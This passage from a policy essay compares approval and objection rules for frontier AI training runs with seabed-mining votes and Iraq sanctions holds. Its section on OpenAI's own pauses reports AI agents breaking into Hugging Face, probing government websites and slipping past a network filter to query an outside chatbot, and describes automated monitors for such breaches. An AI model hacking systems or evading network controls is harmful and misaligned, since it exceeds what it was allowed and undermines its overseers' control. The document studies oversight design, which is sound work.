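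OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release. It adds that policymakers would still have to build much of what the plan depends on, including the organisations that would do the assessing.

About a month after the shutdown, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers with industry funding and government supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United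 States, whatever country they came from.

Hassabis's plan starts with a review that does not block releases and ends with an approval requirement, under which a model must pass the body's tests before it can be sold in the American market. He does not say how long the body may take to test a model once passing is compulsory. If the 30 days became a deadline, someone would still have to decide whether a model could go on sale if its tests were unfinished.

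The plan could not easily extend to training, because a model's benchmark scores would determine whether the rules cover it, and nobody can score a model before it exists. Hassabis does mention that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", but he does not specify who would decide this.

### Proposals that reach the training run

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes how a government could move in stages from requiring notice of training runs to requiring approval. Developers would first have to notify the government of very large runs, which he puts at about 10²⁶ FLOP. As models became more capable, the government would also require a risk assessment before training. The developer might file a safety case covering the model's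 expected abilities, its security against theft and the plans for testing it. In the last stage, a regulator would have to approve the run, much as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Belfield says a training run should not happen if regulators cannot assure themselves that the risks are low enough. Both burdens fall on the developer, and the run could not go ahead if the regulator never replied. After training, the regulator would also decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models.

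Under his plan, each country's own regulator would review individual training runs. He also proposes an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would write common standards, check whether governments and companies followed them, and perhaps send auditors into data centres. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules, so a government that approved every run would risk its chip supply. But no foreign state could stop a particular run by withholding a vote.

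Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a FLOP threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would periodically examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it would need the participation of the United States and China to be effective.

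Two sentences in the recommendation put the burden of proof on different parties, which matters when the evidence is unclear. In one, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the other, training pauses if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Suppose an institute tests a half-trained model and cannot tell whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The institute is not convinced that the model is safe, but training would continue because only a determination that the risk is unacceptable triggers the pause. The treaty is therefore closer to an objection rule than the phrase "should be convinced" suggests, although the institutes could shift the burden to the developer by using their option to demand a safety case.

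The proposal is also less international than it sounds, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. Those tests require secret access and security clearances. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes would need to accept one another's results. An American institute would then judge American models and a Chinese one Chinese models. The recommendations include no vote or appeal if one institute does not believe another's results.

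Other proposals avoid part of the problem by leaving the reviewer less to decide. Scholefield and colleagues review several such plans, including one by the campaigner Tolga Bilge. He would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody develop them above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation certify whole countries, while firms would need a licence to train above 10²⁴ FLOP and sellers of computing power could turn away firms without one. The lowest threshold for regulation in these plans ranges from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. A reviewer under the strictest plan would have to examine runs as small as one ten-thousandth the size of the smallest covered by the most lenient plan, and presumably far more of them.

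Governments would also need a rule for changing the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how countries could later raise an agreed ceiling on training. A limit with a fixed term ends unless members vote to extend it, whereas a limit that can be raised only with the approval of a council of experts stays in place until the council approves an increase. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify when development could safely go ahead. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

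Finke mentions a stricter arrangement from the research literature, in which member states jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any member could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Development would therefore require affirmative approval from every member, and the machines would enforce this requirement. To be cautious, Finke assumes that no such system will be available.

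| Rule or proposal | What the review can stop | Reviewer | Who must persuade | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale in Europe | European Commission | Developer on the model's status, Commission on risk measures | Training and release continue |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | US agencies, by invitation | Nobody | Release goes ahead |
| Amodei | Release | US agency | Probably the developer | Probably no release |
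| Hassabis, once tests are compulsory | Release in the US | US standards body | Developer | No release, unless the rules set a deadline |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training | National institutes under a treaty | Institutes, to trigger a pause | Training continues |
| Belfield, last stage | Training and release | National regulators | Developer | No training |

### When OpenAI stopped its own training

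The best evidence on interrupting a training run comes from OpenAI, which interrupted one of its own. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, according to an August report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

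That level comes from OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*. When a model reaches it, the framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI handles the review itself. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that right after the break-in the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Some restarted under new controls, and others needed further changes. Later the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to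 release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

Before that run could proceed, OpenAI wanted smaller training runs and tests to show how the model behaved, confirm that the safeguards worked and provide more evidence of alignment (that the model does what its developers intend). These requirements resemble those in a conditional approval, but the post gives no measurable standard for meeting them, and no outsider had to agree that OpenAI had met them. The company let the run go ahead on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

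OpenAI has a much firmer rule for alarms during a run. Automated monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat the safeguards, and they alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause, and whoever wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. The November MIRI draft has the opposite default if a government vetoes a pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power that it covers.

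The new controls did not prevent another stop. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the decision to resume was again its own.

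These episodes are good evidence that a developer can interrupt large training runs, restart them later and sort the dangerous jobs from the harmless ones, but they do not establish that an outside reviewer could do the same. OpenAI's staff knew which jobs had access to the internet and which systems they shared, and a foreign inspector would need much of that information to order anything narrower than a complete stop. The company reported "great cost and delays" without giving figures, so the cost of delay, D in the earlier inequality, remains about as uncertain as before.

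### Objections to pre-approval

Companies complain most about delay. The draft US order that circulated in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days with a new model. BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The White House withdrew that draft over worries that it would block innovation, and the signed order allows up to 30 days.

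Finke assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. On that assumption, a 90-day review would use up 42% of the lead, a 30-day review 14%, and a 14-day review about 7%. The loss happens only once if a company can keep working on its next model during the review. These figures assume that only American companies have to wait. If an international reviewer delayed both countries' developers equally, the gap between them would stay the same, which is one of the better arguments for making the review international.

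Belfield argues instead that sharing risk assessments with a regulator would add little burden. Frontier runs are expensive, each company starts only one or two a year, and companies already assess the risks when they plan these runs, long in advance. This argument works well for the first training of a large new model, but less well for reinforcement learning and other further training, which OpenAI had to sort through job by job in August. A reviewer that had to approve each of those jobs in advance would need either a large staff or a way to approve whole classes of work together.

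Another worry is regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their regulator or use it against competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would provoke accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei's framework does exempt small companies, as does Hassabis's plan. The exemption protects start-ups at first, but a company about to outgrow it would have to pay for audits that its established rivals could afford more easily.

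The body Hassabis proposes would get most of its money from industry, and the leading companies would help to write the first tests. He wants independent experts on the board, where they would form a majority, according to TechCentral. He also wants the body to have its own secret tests later, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. But Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies could solve their problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

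A government can capture a reviewer too. TechCentral points out that under Hassabis's plan, Washington would keep the export powers it used in June, and African governments would have no voice in deciding which models reached their markets. An international council would give other countries some say, though rival governments could use their votes to obstruct each other's companies.

Critics of pre-approval also doubt that anyone can test models well enough to justify approval. Scholefield and colleagues accept much of this. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's results, and nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability or way to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

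Whether weak tests favour one design over another depends on who bears the uncertainty. The researcher Luca Righetti notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology falls far short of making a weapon. He assumes that governments would have to show the danger, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries do. They admit that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions, and suggest broader risk assessments in the meantime.

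A workable treaty would need a standard between full proof of safety from developers, which would prevent every frontier run, and full proof of danger from the reviewer, which would let it stop almost none. The standard could vary with the size of the run or the results of earlier models.

Safety is harder to argue for before training than before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases for systems that a company wants "to deploy in a given context". A developer asking to begin training would instead need to argue that nobody can steal the unfinished model, that it cannot act outside its test environment, and that staff will notice dangerous abilities and stop in time. Much of the evidence for this is about security and monitoring, which a reviewer can inspect before a model exists. A developer could supply some of the rest by learning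 from smaller runs first, as in OpenAI's August plan.

Supporters of voluntary review argue that companies will cooperate without being required to. Hassabis expects developers to want the prestige of belonging to the tested group. Wheeler counters with the examples of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee on bank supervision. He argues that both succeeded because countries or banks that ignored them faced real penalties.

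China is the hardest case for any body based in Washington. Hassabis would apply his standards to Chinese models, but he does not explain how the body would get Chinese companies to submit them. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, and he has released his company's latest model for anyone to download. A regulator can take a model off the American market, as the US government did with Fable 5, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. For such models, a review after release is almost useless, and a review before training would require the Chinese government to agree.

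### Talks between governments

American AI company heads mostly want Washington to lead. According to Axios, Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach that could certify compliance and limit access to dangerous systems. AI company heads made a similar pitch to G7 leaders at their Évian summit in June 2026, and Altman called for a US-led international forum in July. These proposals cover standards and access to finished models, and none would give other countries a vote on whether an American company may begin a training run.

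The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. On 25 September, after a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China calls it an AI dialogue. An incident channel is for reporting things that have already gone wrong, so it gives neither government a say before the other's companies train a model. Advance notice of large training runs, which Scher and colleagues suggest as an early stage of their plan, would be a modest addition to such a channel. A right to object would need much more, including a way for each government to check what the other's companies were about to train.

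## Seabed mining: approved unless two thirds of a council refuse

The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica reviews mining projects as an international body would review AI training runs. Companies must submit their projects before starting them, and member states vote on them. The Authority governs the seabed beyond national waters, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls "the Area" and declares to be the common heritage of mankind. Companies mostly want the nodules there, which are potato-sized lumps of rock that contain manganese and cobalt.

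A company needs a government sponsor and must submit a "plan of work" to explore or to mine (the treaties call mining "exploitation"). The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine. The Authority has therefore never used its voting rules on an application to mine.

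### How the experts' advice sets the default

The rules come from the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities. This treaty amended the Convention and prevails where the two conflict.

The applicant files its plan with an environmental impact assessment and a programme of ocean studies. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of specialists in mining, oceanography, environmental protection and law, reviews the plan. The Convention provides for 15 members, chosen by the Council, which can add more. The commission decides by a majority of those voting and may base its advice only on grounds listed in an annex to the Convention, such as whether the applicant is qualified.

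The plan then goes to the Council, which has 36 member states. If the commission recommends the plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority in each of the Council's "chambers", vote to refuse it. If the Council does not decide within 60 days, or a longer period that it sets, the plan counts as approved.

If the commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the plan fails unless two thirds of the Council members voting approve it. A majority against it in any one chamber also blocks it.

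The applicant therefore has to persuade the commission, but after that, its opponents in the Council have to persuade enough other members to refuse. If the Council refuses, the applicant can use the Convention's dispute settlement procedures.

The chambers represent economic interests. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals found in the Area, four to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same metals from mines on land. Another six go to developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states, and 18 are allocated by region. Each of the first three groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries in the remaining 24 seats form a fourth. The richer countries elected by region belong to no chamber.

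### Thirty-four votes against, and the plan goes ahead

If the commission has recommended a mine and all 36 Council members vote, refusing it takes two thirds of the votes, or 24. With 23 votes against and 13 in favor, the mine goes ahead even though 64% of the members voted to refuse it.

Opponents can have a much larger majority than this and still lose. Suppose 34 members vote to refuse, and the mine's two supporters both sit in the investors' chamber. That chamber is then split two against two, so it has no majority for refusal, and the mine goes ahead with the support of 6% of the Council. If the other three investors abstained, the vote of a single investor state could be enough. In that case, if all 15 members of the commission had voted on the plan, the mine could be approved with the votes of only eight experts and one state.

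| Vote in the Council, all 36 voting | Commission recommended the plan | Commission advised against it or made no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for (both investors), 34 against | Plan approved | Plan fails |
| 13 for, 23 against | Plan approved | Plan fails |
| 12 for, 24 against, with a majority against in every chamber | Plan refused | Plan fails |
| 20 for, 16 against | Plan approved | Plan fails |
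| 24 for, 12 against, with no chamber opposed | Plan approved | Plan approved |
| No decision within 60 days | Plan approved | Plan fails |

Abstentions decided the result in the earlier example of a 15-member council, but here they are left out of the overall count. If 12 of the 36 members abstain, 16 of the remaining 24 can refuse a recommended plan, provided they also have the required majority in each chamber.

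Opponents who cannot refuse a plan may still be able to delay it. The 1994 Agreement does not specify how many votes the Council needs to extend the 60 days, or how often it may do so. If an extension counts as a question of procedure, a simple majority is enough, and the 23 opponents in the example could delay the mine. If it counts as a question of substance, they would again be one vote short. The Council may also put off any decision until it has exhausted efforts to reach consensus, and the Agreement sets no time limit on those efforts.

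### What the 1994 Agreement changed

Before 1994, refusing a plan that the commission had recommended was even harder. Under Article 162 of the Convention, the plan counted as approved unless a Council member objected in writing within 14 days and alleged a specific breach of the requirements for plans of work. If conciliation failed and the member maintained its objection, the plan was still approved unless the Council, excluding the applicant's sponsor, refused it by consensus. Consensus means that no member formally objects, so any one of the remaining members could block a refusal.

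Under the 1994 rule, a supporter can block a refusal with 12 allies anywhere in the Council or, when everyone votes, with one ally in the same four-member chamber. Opponents no longer have to allege a specific breach, and the sponsor may now vote. If we consider only refusals, the change mainly helped opponents.

States with money in seabed mining gained in other ways. A plan without the commission's support used to need three quarters of the votes cast, or 27 in a full Council, and now needs 24. Importers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four states, and any three states in one of these chambers can now block most other Council decisions of substance. The same treaty removed the Convention's ceiling on seabed production and a clause on compulsory transfer of technology, and required mining to follow "sound commercial principles".

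These changes were meant to win over the industrialised countries, above all the United States, which had rejected the Convention's mining rules in 1982. One of the importers' seats is reserved, if it wants it, for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in 1994, which was the United States. A lawyer interviewed in Eco-Business' *Q&A* points out that the United States negotiated the changes it wanted and signed the Agreement. But it never ratified the treaties, and its seat remains unused.

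Requiring a majority in every chamber also protects applicants from competitors. Countries that export cobalt or nickel from mines on land have a reason to refuse a seabed mine, but they cannot do so unless the importers and investors, who want the metal, agree.

### Nauru starts the clock

The Authority has rules for exploring three types of mineral deposit, but it has never finished the mining rules that the Council needs to judge a plan. The negotiators of 1994 foresaw this and added what diplomats call the two-year rule, in section 1, paragraph 15 of the Agreement's annex. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules, and the Council then has two years to adopt them. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the Convention, any rules it has adopted provisionally,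 and general principles such as equal treatment of contractors.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 11,500 people, invoked the rule in June 2021. Its company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), is a wholly owned subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian start-up, according to the German science news service idw. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023.

### The argument over "provisionally approve"

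As the deadline approached, the Council asked two diplomats, from Belgium and Singapore, to find out how members understood the rule. They reported in the International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note to the Council on the informal intersessional dialogue* (2023).

Most participants agreed that the Council would not have to approve a plan automatically and could refuse it, because the word "consider" implied an assessment. Several delegations added that a refusal had to be in good faith and based on the criteria in the rule. A few also read the two-year deadline as a duty to make every effort to finish the regulations in time, so that the Council could lawfully keep negotiating after it passed. According to a legal opinion published by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American foundation, the Authority had to use its best endeavours to finish on time and, if it failed,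 had to consider any application for provisional approval.

Delegations disagreed about whether the Council could postpone an application until it had rules. Opponents found no legal basis for postponement and noted that the Convention requires the Authority to take up proposed plans every fourth month. One delegation called postponement "clearly ultra vires", or beyond the Council's legal powers. Supporters relied on the Council's powers to extend the 60 days and to defer decisions while it sought consensus. Some argued that the Council would be "bound to disapprove" an application, because without environmental standards nobody could show that a mine met the Convention's duty to protect the marine environment.

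Delegations also disagreed about when the Council must consider pending plans. The treaty requires it to do so if it has not completed the "elaboration" of the rules. A few delegations took "elaboration" to mean only drafting, which would let the Council avoid ever considering a plan by finishing a text and declining to adopt it. Others thought the treaty used "elaborate" and "adopt" interchangeably.

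The commission's role mattered most, because its recommendation decides which voting rule applies. If it recommended a mine and the Council did nothing, the mine could be approved automatically after 60 days, before anyone had agreed on the standards for mines. Some delegations argued that the commission could not lawfully recommend any plan, since plans must comply with the Authority's rules and there were none yet. Others replied that it had to review every plan and could use the criteria in the two-year rule. But most agreed that neither treaty obliges the commission to recommend approval or refusal, and several added that the Council could direct it to make no recommendation until the rules were complete. A plan would then need 24 votes in a full Council instead of 13, and would not be approved if the Council did nothing.

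The Council could adopt such a directive only with enough votes, so supporters of mining might be able to block it. The commission could also hold back on its own initiative, and opponents would then not need a directive.

Even a provisional approval might not have let anyone mine. Pradeep Singh, a specialist in the law of the sea, argued in DSM Observer's *Interview with Pradeep A. Singh* (2022) that the Authority could approve a plan but sign the contract only once the regulations were in force, and that no mining could begin before then. His interviewer objected that this seemed to defeat the purpose of the rule, and Singh disagreed. But a company with such an approval would still have to wait for the regulations, the delay Nauru had tried to end.

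### After the deadline

In March 2023 the Council decided that companies should not mine commercially without rules, but recorded that its members still disagreed about how to interpret the two-year rule (summarised in a legal opinion, Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025). The deadline passed on 9 July, and the Council's session ended on 21 July with the rules unfinished, as Mining Magazine reported. NORI had not applied, so the Council never had to choose between the interpretations.

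At the Council's meeting in March 2026, members still disagreed about how to share the benefits of mining, who would be liable for damage and how to compensate for environmental harm, according to *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, wanted the rules finished by the end of the year. A campaigner quoted in Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements. According to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026), the annual session closed at the end of July with no agreement.

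By then The Metals Company had turned to the US government. The United States is not a member of the Authority, and a 1980 US law lets American companies apply to their own government to mine in international waters. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits. In January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency in charge, began letting companies seek permission for both exploration and mining in a single application. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres in the Pacific, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of that area overlaps the zones where NORI and a sister company in Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

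NOAA had planned to decide by the end of October whether to certify the application, but in November the company disclosed that the agency now expected to decide by mid-December. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a column in favour of the project, explains that certification would only open the next stage, in which NOAA would write an environmental impact statement and take more public comments. Some headlines described the certification decision as a decision on the permit.

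Under the American procedure, NOAA has to approve a mine and the company has to show that it has the money, equipment and expertise. This looks stricter than the Authority's procedure, but NOAA wants to approve mines, and an approval requirement gives little protection if the reviewer has already promised the result. *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a blog post by the industry commentator Van Dyke, reports that NOAA's undersecretary, Erik Noble, told an industry conference that the agency would issue its first mining permit within 12 months. Two conservation groups have sued over an earlier certification, for exploration, saying that NOAA published none of the application materials, including studies of the likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration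 Permit*, 2026).

Washington's right to issue such permits is also unclear. NOAA regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The lawyer interviewed by Eco-Business argued that a state that has signed a treaty must not undermine its purpose, which would apply to the United States because it signed the 1994 Agreement. The Convention forbids its members to recognise claims to seabed minerals made outside the Authority, so a company with an American permit could have trouble selling its metal abroad.

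The Authority's commission has been investigating whether contractors, including NORI and its Tongan sister company, broke their contracts by supporting the American plan. The Council nevertheless extended a disputed exploration contract in July 2026. The contract was NORI's, according to a Greenpeace statement republished by the Czech news site Ekolist.cz.

### For and against the two-year rule

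The best argument for the rule is that, without a deadline, states that lack the votes to refuse a mine could stop all mining by never finishing the regulations. The Convention requires the Council to adopt those regulations by consensus, so a single government can delay them indefinitely. *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation*, an analysis from UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, concludes that the rule was apparently meant to keep the seabed accessible if the Council deadlocked.

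Current numbers support this argument. Forty-six countries want a pause in seabed mining, according to Alberts and Alegría, which is about 27% of the Authority's 172 members. That is far short of two thirds, but the pause is in effect already in place. An investor who has explored for years under a contract could reasonably feel that the Council had refused the mine without a vote.

Greenpeace International (2023) answered that a single company was setting the timetable for the whole Authority. The applicant chooses when to start the clock, even if scientists don't yet know enough to write good standards. IDDRI (2023), a French policy institute, judged that the legal and institutional framework was not ready. Delegations in the 2023 talks cited the lack of baseline data on deep-sea life, the Authority's limited capacity to inspect mines, and unsettled financial terms.

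Because the rule refers to equal treatment, if the Council approved one mine on weak conditions, later applicants could argue that they were entitled to the same terms. The first approval would then set the standard that the members had failed to write. The Council could still issue emergency orders to suspend mining, and it can close areas to mining when there is "substantial evidence" of a risk of serious harm. But without baseline data, it would be hard to show what a mine had damaged.

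The deadline sped up the talks but produced neither regulations nor a mine. Pew's 2025 opinion describes members negotiating "energetically" in 2023. The deadline's vague wording is probably part of the reason it failed to produce either. Companies could not know whether an application would bring a contract, a refusal or a long wait, and governments opposed to mining had enough arguments for delay that missing the deadline did not scare them into compromising.

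A treaty on training runs could face the same problem when it takes effect, because researchers have not agreed on tests that would show a run is safe. Its drafters could let early applications wait, or have the reviewer judge them by interim standards that expire on a fixed date. If they chose interim standards, they would need to state whether a provisional approval allows the developer to start training.

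## UN sanctions on Iraq: one member could hold a contract

A single member of the UN committee that reviewed exports to Iraq could hold a contract, whereas refusing a seabed mine that the experts have recommended takes two thirds of the votes in the Seabed Authority's Council.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq. The Council set up the 661 Committee, made up of its own 15 member states, to decide on exceptions. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of the Independent Inquiry Committee led by former US Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker, describes how the 661 Committee worked.

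At its second meeting, the 661 Committee decided to act only by consensus, and the minutes give no reason. The consensus rule gave all fifteen members a veto, including the ten temporary ones. In the Security Council, nine votes are enough to act unless one of the five permanent members vetoes.

### Two days for food, seven for other goods

In 1996 the UN and Iraq agreed on the oil-for-food programme. Iraq could sell oil again, but buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and Iraq could spend its share only on approved civilian goods. By 2003 it had sold more than $64 billion of oil.

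A company that wanted to sell goods to Iraq first signed a contract with an Iraqi ministry. The company's government sent the contract to the UN, where staff (from October 1997, those of the Office of the Iraq Programme) checked the paperwork and the price. Committee members then had two days to object to a contract for food or medicine, and seven days for anything else. If nobody objected, the contract passed.

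A member that wanted more information could put a contract on hold. The hold had no time limit and lasted until that member withdrew it, and the other 14 members could not outvote the objector. The supplier had to satisfy the most suspicious government, which did not have to show that the goods were dangerous. The short deadlines therefore bound only members that had no doubts, much as the 30-day limit in MIRI's September draft would bind only an agency that did not want an extension.

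### Five billion dollars on hold

Holds were fairly rare at first. In January 1999 members were holding 115 contracts for oil-industry spare parts, worth about $45 million, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Welcome Increase in the Number of Spare Parts Contracts Approved* (1999). In March 2000 Peter Hain, a British Foreign Office minister, told the UK Parliament that the UN had received more than 17,500 applications, worth about $14.5 billion, and had approved over 96% of them. Britain was holding 166 applications.

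The programme, though, had expanded from food and medicine into electricity, transport and other infrastructure, where civilian and military equipment are harder to tell apart. In December 1999 the Security Council also lifted the limit on oil sales, which let Iraq buy more. Holds made up 10.6% of the contracts sent to the committee in July 2000 and 17.5% in January 2001, according to figures collected by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions.

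The UN Office of the Iraq Programme reported that contracts on hold were worth $3.18 billion in February 2001 and $4.51 billion that December. Their value peaked at about $5.3 billion in February 2002. The office's *Weekly Update* (2002) for early March reported 2,093 contracts on hold, including 1,436 for humanitarian goods worth about $4.6 billion and 657 for oil-industry equipment worth $710 million.

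In November 2000 transport and telecommunications accounted for almost half of the contracts on hold. Water and sanitation, agriculture and food-handling equipment also had high rates of holds. In one week of May 2001 members placed new holds on contracts worth $238 million, including one electricity contract worth $147 million. The new holds also covered diesel locomotives and FM radio equipment, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Members usually said that the technical specifications were incomplete or that the goods had a possible "dual use", meaning that both the army and civilians could use them.

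American and British officials estimated that the United States had placed about 90% of the holds and Britain about 10%. The Netherlands, Norway and Syria told the Volcker inquiry that they had never placed one. Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) valued the contracts that Britain also objected to at $500,000, but this may be an error for $500 million, which would fit the officials' estimate.

The imbalance arose because most committee members left the review of applications to the United States and Britain. The American mission sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. Britain had a similar process. Germany and Japan also read applications closely while they had seats. Only the United States and Britain received the complete contracts, because only they had asked for them. If neither found a problem, a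 contract was likely to pass with little scrutiny from other members.

### Trucks for food, trucks for the army

In its *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001), the Government of Iraq accused the United States and Britain of obstructing aid "on the flimsiest of grounds and pretexts". Benon Sevan, who ran the UN's Iraq office, said in August 2000 that holds affected only about 10% of the total but fell on goods that the rest of the programme needed. "You can't distribute supplies if you don't have trucks," he told reporters, in a Reuters story that CASI circulated. Barrow (2002), in *UN Concern at Blocked Iraq Deals*, reported for the BBC that by January 2002 Sevan was expressing "grave concern" about the growing backlog. French officials thought that holds also encouraged smuggling, and a Dutch official suspected that Washington was using them to bring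 down the Iraqi government.

Some of the critics had interests of their own. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that Sevan had secretly obtained rights to Iraqi oil for a small trading company and had corruptly made nearly $150,000 by doing so. Iraq also favoured suppliers from countries that wanted an end to sanctions. Russian companies sold it $3.8 billion of goods and French companies $3.0 billion, while American and British companies together sold $406.5 million. However, the two governments placing the holds therefore had few exporters to answer to. A state that could delay a rival's training run without hurting its own companies would be in a similar position.

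The United States replied that Iraq might use the goods to rebuild its chemical, biological, nuclear or missile programmes. An American official acknowledged that his government defined dual use more broadly than other members did, but said this protected the sanctions. Iraq had no UN weapons inspectors from December 1998 to November 2002. UN observers still monitored the distribution of aid, but they could not replace inspectors who could recognise a weapons factory. In the earlier inequality, r was low, which favoured stopping suspicious goods before they arrived.

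The Volcker inquiry later found good evidence that Iraq was diverting goods. Senior officials had told civilian ministries to buy for the defence ministry and the intelligence services, which could not buy through the programme themselves. They most often bought vehicles, especially trucks. Sevan was right that the programme needed trucks, but the Americans were also right to worry about where they would go. Reviewers could not tell from a contract and a specification who would use them.

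Holds explain only part of Iraq's shortages. In December 2001 the UN had approved contracts worth $30.6 billion, and contracts worth $4.51 billion were on hold, about 13% of the combined value. Approved goods worth $13 billion, almost three times the value on hold, had not yet arrived. These figures understate the harm from holds where a missing part, such as a pump for an otherwise complete water plant, made other deliveries useless.

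### Overpriced contracts that passed

From 2000, Iraq required many suppliers to pay it a secret commission, usually about 10% of the contract, outside the UN account. Suppliers could raise their prices to cover the payment, so the money came out of the fund for Iraqi civilians.

In 2001 and 2002 the UN's Iraq office warned the committee about prices in at least 70 applications. One report put school desks at about 50% above the price in earlier contracts, and another put computers at about twice their market value. Members placed only one of the 70 on hold because of its price, a contract for CD-ROMs with high charges for delivery and after-sales service. The United States held 33 of the 70, 32 of them for other reasons. Suppliers eventually delivered on 46 of the contracts, and the UN paid them. The inquiry found that Iraq had demanded kickbacks on at least 45 of the 70, worth about $9.2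 million in total.

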